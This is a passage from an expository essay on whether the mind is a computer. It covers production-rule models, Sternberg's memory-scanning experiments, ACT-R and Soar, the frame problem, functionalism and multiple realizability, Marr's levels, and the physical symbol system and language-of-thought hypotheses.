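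Anderson's own twelve rules need fourteen cycles for this sum, because setting up and completing each subgoal takes extra steps. They also have to retrieve the fact that 7 and 5 make 12 from a separate long-term memory. When several rules fit at once, a production system needs a way to choose, and Anderson's favors the more specific rule. For example, it applies "IF the goal is the plural of *man*, THEN say *men*" instead of the general rule that adds an *s*. A rule also gains strength each time it works, which makes it more likely to be chosen later.

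### Do people solve problems this way?

To find out what steps people take, Newell and Simon asked them to think aloud. In protocol analysis, the researcher records and transcribes everything a person says while working on a problem, then infers from it what the person knew at each moment. In the early 1970s Waterman and Newell were trying to automate this analysis. Newell and colleagues distinguished thinking aloud from offering theories about one's own mind. Talking while working is behaviour, just as circling an answer on a test is, and the researcher can compare it with a printout of the program's steps.

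One of their puzzles was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits to the other nine letters. Someone who tested five a minute would need about seven weeks without a break, but many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less. They start with the columns that allow the fewest possibilities. In the rightmost column, 5 + 5 gives T = 0 and a carry of 1. In the second column from the left, O + E = O, so E must be 0 or 9, and 0 is taken, so E is 9. In the third column from the right, A + A plus any carry must then make 9, so A is 4 and the carry is 1. R is odd, because it is the last digit of two Ls plus a carry, and more than 5, because it is D + G plus any carry. Since 9 is taken, R is 7. L is then 8 and G is 1, which leaves only N, B and O to try.

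The people Simon and Newell studied filled in the letters in roughly this order. Simon and Newell took that as evidence that people work on one thing at a time and can hold only a few things in mind. But, as they acknowledged, the order comes from the puzzle, so any sensible solver would follow much the same one, whatever went on inside it. A flexible mind adapts to its task, so its behavior reveals how it works mainly when the task strains it.

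Chess provides better evidence because players don't search in the most efficient way. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that they follow one line of moves to a position they can judge, then go back to the start and follow another. MATER, a program that finds checkmates, searched less by keeping a list of all the positions it had reached and always continuing from the most promising. A person would have to remember that whole list, so the players' method is what one would expect of a mind with a small short-term memory and slow storage in long-term memory.

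Simon and Newell admitted that they had tested the theory in detail on only three kinds of task (chess, logic and letter puzzles), all of them well defined. The theory also covered only what happens after a person has found a way to represent the problem. Suppose 109 players enter a knockout tennis tournament and you want to know how many matches they will play. You could search through possible draws for a very long time, or you could notice that each match eliminates one player, so the answer is 108. Most of the thinking here goes into finding the second way to represent the problem, and the theory did not explain how people find it.

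### Timing a search of memory

Saul Sternberg, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, looked for single mental steps by timing them. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966), students saw between one and six digits, one after another, and then a test digit. They pulled one lever if the test digit had been on the list and another if it had not. The eight students whose results he reported made mistakes on only 1.3 per cent of trials, so he focused on how long they took. Each extra digit on the list added 37.9 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to the average time. A straight line fitted the averages almost perfectly, rising from about 435 milliseconds for one digit to about 625 for six. When six other students used the same list for many trials in a row, each extra digit added 38.3 milliseconds.

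This looks like a program comparing the test digit with the items on the list one at a time. For lists of two or more digits, Sternberg found that the lines for "yes" and "no" answers rose almost equally steeply. If people stopped when they found a match, they would check about half the list on average before a "yes", and the "yes" line would rise half as steeply as the "no" line. Sternberg concluded that people scan the whole list even after finding a match, perhaps because checking for a match after each comparison would take longer than finishing the list.

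Sternberg also considered whether people compare all the items at once. If every comparison started and ended together, longer lists would take no longer. If the comparisons started together but varied independently in duration, the answer would have to wait for the slowest, and the slowest of six tends to finish later than the slowest of two. He calculated the most this delay could grow as the list got longer, and his students' response times grew by more.

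His calculation assumed that the comparisons do not slow one another down. In the 1970s the psychologist James Townsend showed that if they do, checking all the items at once can take the same average time as checking them in turn. Suppose the comparisons share a fixed capacity, enough to complete one every 38 milliseconds on average. With six items, each gets a sixth of the capacity, and the first comparison to finish takes 38 milliseconds on average. The remaining five then divide the capacity, the next finishes after another 38 milliseconds, and so on. The total averages 38 milliseconds per item, so researchers cannot tell from a straight line which process produced it.

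In 2016, Sternberg reviewed fifty years of rival explanations and still concluded that a complete one-by-one search was the best, according to *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, a student guide from Emory University. Even if he is right, his experiment supports step-by-step processing but not if-then rules in particular, because many kinds of mechanism can search a list one item at a time.

### ACT-R, Soar and the Common Model

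Newell (1972) put Sternberg's result in a long list of separate findings in psychology, and complained that researchers spent their effort on either-or questions about each one. He wanted a single system that would do many tasks, so that a fix for one task could not break another unnoticed. Such a system is called a cognitive architecture. Its memories and cycle stay the same, and the modeller adds rules and facts for each task.

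Newell's own architecture was Soar, which he developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the 1980s. The National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997) describes it as the result of decades spent overcoming the inflexibility of his early programs. When Soar's rules do not settle what to do next, it creates a subgoal to find out and stores the result as a new rule. For example, if no rule gives the sum of 7 + 5, Soar might count up from 7, then store a rule that gives the answer at once the next time.

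Anderson's architecture, ACT-R, fires one rule about every 50 milliseconds and keeps facts in a separate memory, where they fade with time. Leaving aside context and chance variation, the time it takes to recall a fact is proportional to 1/(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …), where each t is the number of seconds since one of the person's past uses of the fact. If you used "7 + 5 = 12" 16 seconds ago, the sum in brackets is 0.25. If you also used it 4 seconds ago, the sum is 0.75, and recall should take a third as long. The equation fits the results of many memory experiments with few adjustable numbers, but it describes the memory for facts and would work just as well without if-then rules.

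ACT-R also predicts the results of brain scans. Anderson's group matched each of its parts with a brain region, for example the recall of facts with part of the prefrontal cortex. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which rises and falls over several seconds after a region has been active. The researchers can calculate the signal each region should give from the times when its part of the model is busy. In a 2004 study of adolescents learning to solve equations, one model accounted for both their answer times and their scans. Researchers still have to choose the regions and scale each predicted curve to fit, so a good match supports the model's timing more than its rules.

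In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere noted that Soar, ACT-R and some other architectures had become alike in many ways, and proposed the shared parts as a standard model of the mind, now called the Common Model of Cognition. It consists of perception, movement, working memory, a long-term memory for facts and another for procedures. The procedural memory chooses one action per cycle of roughly 50 milliseconds. In 2021 Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the model on brain scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task. They turned it into a diagram of which brain regions should influence which, and compared it with six other proposals. The Common Model's diagram fitted far better in every task. The result concerns only how the parts connect, though, and a theory with no if-then rules could have the same connections.

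In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues took a large language model and trained it further on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' own models in nearly every experiment, but its millions of learned numbers do not readily show how people make those choices. Also in 2025, Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues used a language model to write and improve short programs that predict the choices of people, rats and fruit flies learning which option pays best. These programs also beat the best models that scientists had written, and a person can read them. They are mostly formulas for learning rather than lists of if-then rules, but they revive the idea that a psychological theory can be a program.

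### Too many possibilities, and the bees

A common objection to rule programs is that the number of possibilities they must search grows explosively with the size of the problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon treated this growth as the main thing a theory of thinking has to explain. They estimated that an exhaustive search would take hundreds or thousands of years to prove theorems that their program, the Logic Theorist, proved in minutes. The program relied on heuristics, or rules of thumb that usually help. For example, it tried substitution only on the roughly 10% of stored theorems that resembled the one it had to prove.

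In their part of the collection by Kelty-Stephen and colleagues, Damian Kelty-Stephen and Madhur Mangalam use combinatorial explosion to argue against the whole computer metaphor. Their example is the travelling-salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route through a number of places. They say that a computer without background knowledge of the layout has to go through every possible order, whereas bees solve the problem with their tiny brains.

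A 2010 study of bees used only four flowers. *Bees do not use nearest-neighbour rules for optimization of multi-location routes* (Lihoreau, Chittka and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which bumblebees foraged among six artificial flowers. Six flowers can be visited in 720 orders, or 360 if a route and its reverse count as one, and a laptop can measure all of them in a fraction of a second. The bees took 80 foraging trips to learn to favour the shortest routes. That was too few to try all 360, so they did use some shortcut, and it was not simply flying to the nearest unvisited flower.

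Computers need not try every route either, though Meadows (2012), in *Understanding the Flight of the Bumblebee*, repeats the common mistake that they must. With 20 places there are about 2.4 billion billion orders, but since 1962 programmers have had a method that finds the shortest route in roughly 400 million steps. It stores the best way through each group of places, so it never has to work that out again. In 2006 a more elaborate program found a route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest. Nobody knows a method that is quick for every layout, which makes the problem hard in theory. But programs that accept a slightly longer route typically come within 1 or 2 per cent of the best, according to *A Simple Iterative Model Accurately Captures Complex Trapline Formation by Bumblebees*.

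Bees also do not always aim for the shortest route. *Trade-off between travel distance and prioritization of high-reward sites in traplining bumblebees* (Lihoreau, Chittka and colleagues, 2011) reports that bees settled on the shortest route round five equally rewarding flowers. When one flower began to offer much more, they went to it first if that lengthened the trip by 18 per cent, but not if it lengthened it by 42 per cent. Biologists have since simulated how such routes develop. One likely method is that the bee remembers its best route so far and favours any new one that turns out shorter. A programmer could write this heuristic as an if-then rule. The bee argument therefore counts against brute-force search, which the founders of the rule-program version also rejected.

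### Single-mindedness

In 1963, four years before his textbook compared psychology to working out a computer's program, Ulric Neisser complained that programs had only one goal. A chess program only plays chess, while a person may be trying to win, impress a friend and avoid hurting the friend's feelings, all with the same move. He added that human thinking grows out of a person's development and never quite loses its connection with emotion.

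Simon replied in 1967 that a system that does one thing at a time can still serve many needs if something can interrupt it. He suggested that emotion often does this, as when fear makes you drop what you are doing. In a production system, one more rule, "IF there is a smell of smoke, THEN make getting out the goal", would be enough to stop the addition at any cycle. A program can therefore be distracted, but this doesn't explain how a person weighs several motives in choosing one chess move. Neither of the early programs had anything like the personal history that Neisser described.

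### Common sense and the frame problem

Six rules are enough for column addition because only the digits matter, whereas in everyday life many other things can matter. The frame problem began in 1969 as the technical problem in logic of how to state what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. Researchers have largely solved that problem, but philosophers use the name for the wider question of how a system can tell which of the things it knows are relevant at a given moment.

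Daniel Dennett illustrated the frame problem with a story about three robots. The first robot's spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It learns that the battery is on a wagon and pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while it is still proving that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot is supposed to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it sits listing thousands of them to ignore.

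Hubert Dreyfus thought that no set of rules could give a program common sense. According to the cognitive science blog iCog, he saw common sense as skills for responding to particular situations rather than a body of facts. People acquire these skills by growing up in a culture and using their bodies. Even if a programmer could write all of common sense down, the program would still have to find the relevant items in an enormous store.

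Anderson's system offers a partial answer. On each cycle, it tests only the rules that mention ideas active in working memory, so it finds relevant rules by association, without deliberating about what to ignore. But the associations have to be good, and somebody has to supply the rules. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc to write down common sense by hand. Its staff eventually entered millions of statements without producing anything like a person's everyday understanding.

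In his survey of objections to computationalism, Miłkowski found that only this one looked plausible at first glance. Since then, systems that learn have changed the argument. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of questions such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." He thought that answering them would take common sense. By 2019 language models were getting more than 90 per cent right, and today's models can handle far harder questions about ordinary situations. These models learned to predict text by adjusting billions of numbers, without anyone writing them rules about trophies and suitcases.

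So Dreyfus was right that common sense is not a list of facts and rules that a programmer could write down. But language models run on ordinary digital computers, and every step they take is a calculation. His objection therefore counts heavily against rule-based programs as an account of everyday understanding, but much less against the idea that understanding could be some kind of computation. A follower of Dreyfus can still say that predicting text is different from having the skills of someone with a body, but that is a separate objection, which would apply to learned systems as much as to rule-based ones.

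### A hundred steps

Nerve cells need a few milliseconds to respond to one another, while a computer's circuits switch millions of times faster. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that this limits theories of the mind. People can recognise a picture or understand a word in about half a second, so the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row. The programs that did such things at the time needed far more steps, often millions.

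Newell and Simon's estimates already fit this limit. The two estimated that each elementary step of thinking takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, and allowed that the early stages of seeing and hearing work in parallel. In ACT-R, each rule takes 50 milliseconds, so ten rules can run in half a second. At that speed, the nine cycles of 27 + 15 would take just under half a second, plus the time to recall the number facts and write the digits.

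Feldman and Ballard's limit also applies within each cycle. In 50 milliseconds, nerve cells have time for perhaps ten or twenty steps in a row, and in that time the system must find which of its thousands of rules fits working memory. It can't check them one at a time, as an ordinary computer does when it runs ACT-R. The brain would have to match all the rules at once, and Anderson's group suggests that the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, do this. So a defender of the rule-program version can accept the limit by holding that thought follows one rule at a time while millions of cells work in parallel to carry it out. But the defender then has to explain how a program can be organised so differently from the brain that runs it.

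## The mind as software and the brain as hardware

Programmers can make one computer behave like another that works differently. A laptop, for example, can run games from a 1980s console without containing the console's chip. A program keeps a record of what each part of the chip would hold, reads the game's instructions one at a time, and updates the record as the chip would have changed. The imitation console is a virtual machine. Someone who wants to know why a character in the game jumps needs to understand the game's instructions but can ignore the laptop's circuits.

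Many cognitive psychologists thought of the mind as a machine that follows one rule at a time, simulated by billions of nerve cells all working at once. This view seemed to justify studying the mind without the brain. Cisek, in the collection by Kelty-Stephen and colleagues, suspects that it appealed to psychologists partly because it excused them from knowing any neuroscience, which was then in its infancy.

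### What the slogan claims

The philosopher John Searle quotes the usual slogan in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*: "the mind is to the brain as the program is to the hardware." In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block explained this idea in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, starting with a program that multiplies.

To multiply 4 by 3, the program sets an answer to 0 and checks whether the second number is 0. If not, it takes 1 away from that number, adds 4 to the answer, and checks again. The answer goes from 0 to 4 to 8 to 12, and the program stops. This explains multiplying in terms of simpler abilities, such as adding and checking for zero. Some of these abilities break down further, until the explanation reaches parts so simple that a program can no longer explain how they work. Block calls these parts primitive processors.

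In a machine that adds two binary digits, the primitive processors are gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and an exclusive-or gate outputs 1 only if its inputs differ. Both gates receive both digits. The exclusive-or gate supplies the right-hand digit of the sum and the AND gate supplies the carry, so 1 + 1 comes out as 10, which is binary for two.

Block describes two ways to build an AND gate. In one, two switches must both close before current reaches an electromagnet, which then closes a third switch. The other uses a cat on a leash and three hungry mice. If the experimenter releases one mouse, the cat pulls only a little, but if two are released, it pulls hard enough to lift a gate that lets the third mouse reach its cheese. The two devices share no parts, but either would do the same job in the adding machine.

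According to the software version, the mind is a program of this kind, and the material that carries out its simplest steps makes no difference to it. Block calls this picture "profoundly unbiological". On this view, the mind is still more than behaviour, because two multipliers can give the same answers while running different programs. Block also thinks psychologists should not ignore biology, since anyone who wanted to discover an alien computer's program would be a fool not to open it up.

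The slogan combines two ideas, and one can be true without the other. The first is that a theorist can describe how the mind is organised without saying what it is made of, so that other materials could have the same organisation. The second is that the brain holds something like a stored program, a set of instructions separate from the machinery that carries them out. The adding machine fits only the first idea, because switches or mice could do its work but it has no instructions to change.

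### Putnam's octopus

The main argument that the material doesn't matter comes from Hilary Putnam, who published it in 1967. He was arguing against philosophers who held that every mental state is identical to a state of the brain, as water is identical to H₂O. Reprinted as Putnam (1975), *The nature of mental states*, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Very different animals share some mental states. A mammal and an octopus can both be hungry.
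2. The physical state that goes with hunger is different in the two animals.
3. If a mental state goes with different physical states, it is not identical to any one of them.
4. So hunger is not identical to any one physical state of the brain.
5. Hungry animals do share a pattern of causes and effects: going without food brings hunger on, hunger makes them look for food, and eating ends it. The best hypothesis is that being hungry consists in having a state with this role.

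Philosophers call the view in the last step functionalism, and they call the idea that different physical states can underlie the same mental state multiple realizability. Putnam's opponents made a claim about all mental states, so he needed only one shared mental state as a counterexample. He described an animal by a table like a Turing machine's, but with sensory signals and movements in place of the tape, and with probabilities. For example, a line might specify that if the animal is in state 3 and its skin signals damage, it pulls back the limb and goes to state 7 with probability 0.9. To feel pain, an animal would also need something like preferences, the ability to learn, and sensors that normally signal damage to its body.

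Critics dispute the claim that the mammal and the octopus share a mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports Mark Couch's argument about their eyes, which people often call the same organ made of different cells. The two eyes contain different pigments and focus differently, so they respond to different light and at different speeds. Putnam's argument requires the eyes to do the same thing, not just similar things. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale add that philosophers describe mental states coarsely ("it wants food") and brain states finely ("it has these cells, connected like this"), and that the two would match if described at the same level of detail. Neuroscientists assume as much when they study monkeys' vision to learn about people's.

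Others deny that the physical states are so different. John Bickle points out that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice use the same chain of molecules to turn new memories into lasting ones. By altering one protein in the chain, researchers have bred animals that learn normally but do not form long-term memories. Ken Aizawa replies that the proteins vary from species to species.

Lawrence Shapiro poses a dilemma about what should count as a different way of doing the same thing. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two ways of pulling a cork, because the metal makes no difference to how they work. But if two devices work in quite different ways, there may be nothing to say about both except that they pull corks. In one experiment, researchers rerouted the nerves from the eyes of ferret embryos to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see with it, but not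 as well as other ferrets. Shapiro and Thomas Polger conclude that the rerouted ferrets' vision is not the same function in a different place.

Their standard seems too strict if any difference in performance means a different function, because then hardly any two people would share the ability to see. Biologists have also found cases that come close to meeting it. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives a lobster's stomach muscles. Hundreds of thousands of versions, with very different connection strengths, produced a rhythm like the real one. This suggests that nervous tissue can do the same thing in many ways, although producing a stomach rhythm is different from thinking.

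David Lewis accepted that hunger goes with different physical states, but denied that this rules out identifying mental states with physical ones. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" can both be true if one is about this week and the other about last week. In the same way, pain could be one physical state in people and another in octopuses. Physicists accept something similar about temperature, which in a gas is the average energy of the molecules' motion, but which even a vacuum can have without any molecules. Lewis's reply preserves a link between psychology and brain science within each species. It does less to undermine functionalism, because the natural explanation for why both states count as pain is that they play the same role.

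Putnam's argument is weakest when used to show that the mind is software. In a 1972 paper, Block and Jerry Fodor pointed out that many ordinary things, such as mousetraps, can have the same function in different materials. Mousetraps don't run programs, so a person can accept every step of the argument and conclude only that hunger, like being a mousetrap, is a matter of what something does. Putnam remarked that everything is a machine with a table under some description, so the table explains something only if it is of a particular kind. By 1988 he had turned the argument against his own theory. If the same belief can go with many brain states, it can presumably go with many programs too.

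### Marr's cash register

The neuroscientist David Marr offered another reason to distinguish what the mind does from the tissue that does it. According to *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence*, Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed that scientists should explain an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level specifies what problem the system solves, the algorithmic level how it solves the problem, and the implementational level what physically carries out the steps. Marr illustrated the levels with a cash register in his 1982 book *Vision*.

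At the computational level, a cash register adds. Marr also wanted to know why it adds rather than multiplies. The reason is what shoppers and shopkeepers think is fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The bill should not change if you put the goods on the counter in a different order, or split them into two piles and pay for each separately. If you return something, you should get back what you paid. Adding the prices meets all these conditions, whereas multiplying them would let you buy two £1 items for £1.

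At the algorithmic level, the register needs a way of writing numbers and a procedure for adding them. It might use ordinary digits, start from the right and carry, as the six rules did with 27 + 15, or it might work in binary. At the implementational level, either toothed wheels or transistors could carry out both procedures.

Marr's levels imply that studying the parts is not enough. You could trace every wheel in a cash register without learning why shops want addition. Marr thought that trying to understand seeing from nerve cells alone was like trying to understand flight from feathers alone. But the levels don't justify a psychologist stopping at the top one, because registers that give the same totals may use different procedures. Small errors can show which procedure a register uses. Most programming languages store 0.1 and 0.2 as binary fractions that are very slightly off, so their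 sum comes out as 0.30000000000000004. A shop whose software handles prices this way may find its accounts a penny out, and knowing that registers add would not explain the error.

Marr also recognised that the choice of procedure depends on the hardware. A procedure with a million sequential steps suits a fast chip, but not nerve cells, which can carry out only about a hundred in the time available. Early in his career he worked out a theory of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, from its wiring. So his levels don't justify ignoring the brain. According to *Multilevel development of cognitive abilities in an artificial neural network*, though, his scheme assumes that the computations a task requires are distinct from their physical implementation. They are distinct in a cash register because engineers designed it that way.

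### Who would program the brain?

The computational neuroscientist Anthony Bell (1999), in *Levels and loops*, denied that brains separate software from hardware as computers do. He called the computer intrinsically dualistic, built so that its physics does not interfere with its logic. When a chip warms up, its voltages drift a little, but the circuits treat anything near the high voltage as 1 and anything near the low voltage as 0, so the drift does not affect the program. In a brain, warmth, hormones and tiredness all change how cells fire. Using a connection can strengthen it, and cells keep rebuilding themselves. Bell's *Biology*, a set of slides from a later talk, locates the adaptive power of living things in the information that flows between levels (proteins, cells, networks) rather than in computation at any one level.

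Bell's contrast is a little too sharp, because nerve cells also protect their signals. A nerve impulse is all or nothing, and a long fibre renews it along the way, so small disturbances often disappear. But protecting signals is far from having software. *Towards neuro-inspired symbolic models of cognition* acknowledges that no one has found a basic set of instructions in the brain, or a store that holds instructions at addresses, though it still asks whether programs could describe what brains do.

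One candidate for the program is the strengths of the connections between brain cells. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* from his 2026 book, Brette objects that this idea relies on a distinction taken from models of the brain. A modeller who simulates a network sets the connection strengths and holds them fixed while the activity of the cells changes, so the strengths look like a program and the activity looks like that program running. In a living brain, the strengths and the activity constantly change and affect each other, and no modeller sets either.

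Penfield believed that the mind programs the brain from outside it. He based this partly on operations in which he stimulated the brains of conscious epilepsy patients with an electrode. When he made a patient's hand move, the patient would say that Penfield had done it. He never found a place where the current made a patient decide something, so he inferred that whatever decides is not part of the brain. But decisions may depend on many regions working together in a way that one electrode could not trigger. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues also reported that stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, gave patients an urge to move. With a stronger current, some believed they had moved when they had not.

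Brette gives two reasons not to replace Penfield's separate mind with evolution as the brain's programmer. Genes specify proteins and constrain how the brain develops, but they contain no map of its connections. Programming also means laying out instructions with a goal in view, whereas natural selection works on random changes with broad effects, such as a larger brain. Brette is right that evolution has no goal, but that doesn't rule out its having produced a program. Computer scientists have bred programs by making random changes and keeping the versions that did best, and the resulting code is a program even though nobody wrote it. Block argues that, on the view that the mind is a program, evolution matters no more to what the mind is than a programmer's intentions matter to what a computer program is. These arguments show that evolution could have given the brain software, but they are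 not evidence that it did.

Brette also rejects the idea that the brain programs itself by learning. Connections change according to particular processes, so a brain can't install any program it likes, and a cat can't teach itself chess. In the 2026 excerpt, he writes that a system is programmable if a user can give it instructions that make it behave in a certain way, and concludes that neither a brain nor a person can literally be a computer. But Sternberg's students heard a rule about digits and levers and immediately followed it. Earlier, in *Brains as Computers*, Brette had allowed that an educated person who carries out a multiplication procedure is, in a trivial sense, literally a computer. That earlier position seems right, since Turing modelled his machines on a person carrying out such a procedure.

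The concession doesn't help the software version much. People follow instructions with minds they already have. They must first hear and understand an instruction, and it would take further evidence to show that hearing and understanding run on a program. Cats and babies have minds but can't follow instructions about levers.

### Computers without programs

The brain could lack software and still compute, just as most Turing machines compute without being programmable. Miłkowski makes this point with the example of a single AND gate. Calling one gate a computer stretches the word, but the history of ENIAC, an early electronic computer finished in 1945, supports him. Its operators at first set it up for each new problem by plugging in cables and turning switches, which could take days. They changed it to read coded instructions from a store only in 1948, but it was already computing before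 then.

If the brain is a computer, it may be more like Block's adding machine, whose construction determines its task, except that the brain slowly rebuilds itself. Brette could accept much of this, since he notes that philosophers usually debate whether the brain computes, not whether it is a computer.

Computationalism can therefore be true even if the mind is not software, but this would weaken some theories. Anderson's, for example, needs something like a changeable program, because his learner stores new rules that the same machinery then carries out. Multiple realizability doesn't depend on software, since the cat-and-mouse gate runs none and yet computes what the electrical gate computes. To argue against the idea that the material is irrelevant, a critic has to show that something about living tissue matters to what the brain does.

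### Energy, timing and living cells

In 2022 the philosopher Paul Thagard argued that what a mind is made of matters, because any real process of thinking uses energy and the amount depends on the material. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and an animal whose brain needed a thousand times as much could not find enough to eat. Miłkowski lists using the same amount of energy as a brain among the biological properties that seem irrelevant to whether a machine can do what people do. A functionalist can even admit that most materials would be hopeless. A brain made of cats and mice, for example, would take years to recognise a face. Functionalism requires only that more than one material could support a mind, and Thagard's argument does not rule that out.

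Timing is more of a problem, because it affects what happens next in a brain. A program gives the same answer on a slow chip as on a fast one. But many connections between nerve cells grow stronger if the sending cell fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weaker if it fires just after. If half the cells in a brain ran slightly late, the brain would learn different things. Critics say that a Turing machine specifies the order of its steps but not how long they take. Miłkowski answers that physical computers run in real time and that some mathematical models of computing include time. Putnam's table could also include durations, so that a line applied only if one signal came within 20 milliseconds of another.

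Some critics hold that a mind requires living cells. Conscious Entities' *Dennett recants* (2017) describes how the biological anthropologist Terrence Deacon and others persuaded Daniel Dennett, long a defender of functionalism, that the metabolism and life cycle of nerve cells matter. Each cell has its own needs, which may underlie the way human thoughts come to be about things. Dennett still allowed that a computer could be conscious if it simulated an entire brain, including every quirk of every cell.

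A functionalist can meet each of these objections by adding the missing detail to the description. But in 2022 the philosopher Rosa Cao pointed out that the more detail a description includes, the fewer materials can satisfy it. If it included enough of what nerve cells do, such as responding to temperature and to chemicals that drift through the tissue, perhaps only something very like a brain would satisfy it. Functionalism would still be true, but psychologists could no longer use it to justify leaving the study of the brain to biologists.

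Experiments can help determine how much detail a description needs. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 cells, from a map of its connections and the type of signal each cell sends. They gave every cell the same simple rule for firing and left out metabolism. When they switched on the cells that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted other cells that respond to sugar and that the fly needs to start feeding. The simulation could do this without most of the biology, but its connections never changed, so the result provides little evidence about learning, where timing matters most.

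For Searle, even a perfect simulation would not settle whether computers can think. In *Can computers think*, he treats mental processes as biological processes caused by the behaviour of the parts of the brain. He often pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. Functionalists reply that some simulations do what they simulate, since a computer that simulates someone adding 27 and 15 really does get 42. The two sides disagree about whether thinking is more like addition, which a computer can perform by simulating it, or more like rain, which it can only represent.

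## Thinking as the manipulation of symbols

A computer can really add because adding on paper consists of replacing some marks with others according to rules. The symbol version of the computer metaphor holds that all thinking works this way. On this view, when you see wet pavements and conclude that it has rained, your brain turns some internal symbols into others. The symbols have meanings, but the brain handles them by their form, much as a child can carry a 1 without thinking about what it stands for.

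### What counts as a symbol

The best-known definition of a symbol comes from *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the lecture Newell and Simon gave in 1975 on receiving the Turing Award. They defined a symbol as a physical pattern that can form part of a larger structure, which they called an expression. Their symbols also designate things, unlike those of logicians, who had treated symbols as meaningless tokens in a game. An expression designates a thing if the system can use the expression to affect the thing or to behave in ways that depend on it. The name "Mum" in a phone's contact list designates a number because the phone can get from the name to the number. If an expression designates a process, such as dialling, the system can also interpret it, which means carrying out the process.

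Symbols can designate other symbols. In the 1950s Newell and Simon began writing programs made of lists, in which an entry could be the address of another list. Colleagues kept asking where the actual data were.

Simon later used the word "symbol" more broadly. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) counted as a symbol any pattern that a system can tell apart from others and that denotes something, including sensory patterns and commands to the muscles. They were answering researchers who held that quick, practical activity does not depend on symbols. By Vera and Simon's definition, even ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's neural network that learned to steer a van from camera images, manipulates symbols. In *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994) objected that Vera and Simon had stretched the original idea too far. If every signal is a symbol, then calling the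 brain a symbol system means little more than that it uses signals.

In the everyday sense, words, road signs and musical notes are also symbols. Newell wrote in 1980 that it was only a hypothesis that the technical notion covers these too. Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, a reply to Vera and Simon, rejected the hypothesis because he thought that structures in the brain are not the same kind of thing as the symbols people write down. The symbol version makes a substantial claim only if "symbol" is defined fairly narrowly, as a pattern that stands for something and that the system can store, copy and combine with others into larger structures.

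### The physical symbol system hypothesis

A physical symbol system is a machine that contains expressions, together with processes that create, change, copy and destroy them. Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. They defined general intelligent action as behaviour that has the same scope as human action and that, in any real situation, suits the system's goals and adapts to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

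Either half could be true without the other. Flapping wings are sufficient for flight, for example, but aeroplanes show that they are not necessary.

Newell and Simon supported their claim that a physical symbol system has sufficient means for intelligent action by pointing to programs that played chess, solved puzzles and interpreted speech. Progress since then has favoured this claim. Language models write essays and pass professional exams, and they run on general-purpose computers, which are very close to what Newell and Simon meant by a physical symbol system.

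Newell and Simon had a weaker case for their claim that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence. It rested on their success in modelling human problem solving and on the lack of a rival theory that specified how intelligence works. Networks that learn from examples have since become such a rival. A language model runs on a symbol system, but the billions of numbers inside it do not individually stand for anything a programmer chose. Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which remains valuable although germs do not cause every disease. But they applied the claim of necessity to any system with general intelligence, so an exception would refute it.

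### Fodor's language of thought

Newell and Simon's hypothesis covers machines as well as people. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed more specifically, in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*, that people think in a mental language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, this idea goes back to the Middle Ages, and William of Ockham worked it out systematically in about 1323. Modern philosophers call the language Mentalese. Its words, such as one for whales and one for mammals, combine into sentences whose meanings depend on the words and how they are arranged.

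On Fodor's theory, believing something means having a Mentalese sentence that plays a certain part in your thinking. Philosophers speak of a "belief box" and a "desire box". If the sentence "there is orange juice in the fridge" is in Mary's belief box and she is thirsty, she goes to the fridge. If it is only in her desire box, she may go to the shop. The boxes stand for different effects on behaviour, not for places in the brain. Fodor required a stored sentence only when a thought causes something, so you can have beliefs without one. For example, you believed that there are no elephants on Jupiter before you read this, though you had probably never thought about it.

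Fodor argued that psychologists' best theories of perception, decision-making and language already assumed a mental language. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that he also borrowed from Chomsky, who had inferred the structure of language from people's ability to produce endless new sentences. Fodor made the same kind of argument about thought.

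Some philosophers have suggested that people think in something more like maps or pictures than sentences. But while a map can show where the concert hall is, it can't express "if the tenor doesn't sing, they will either find another singer or cancel". Many cognitive scientists, including Fodor, have concluded that sentences are only one of several formats the mind uses.

### Rules that nobody stores

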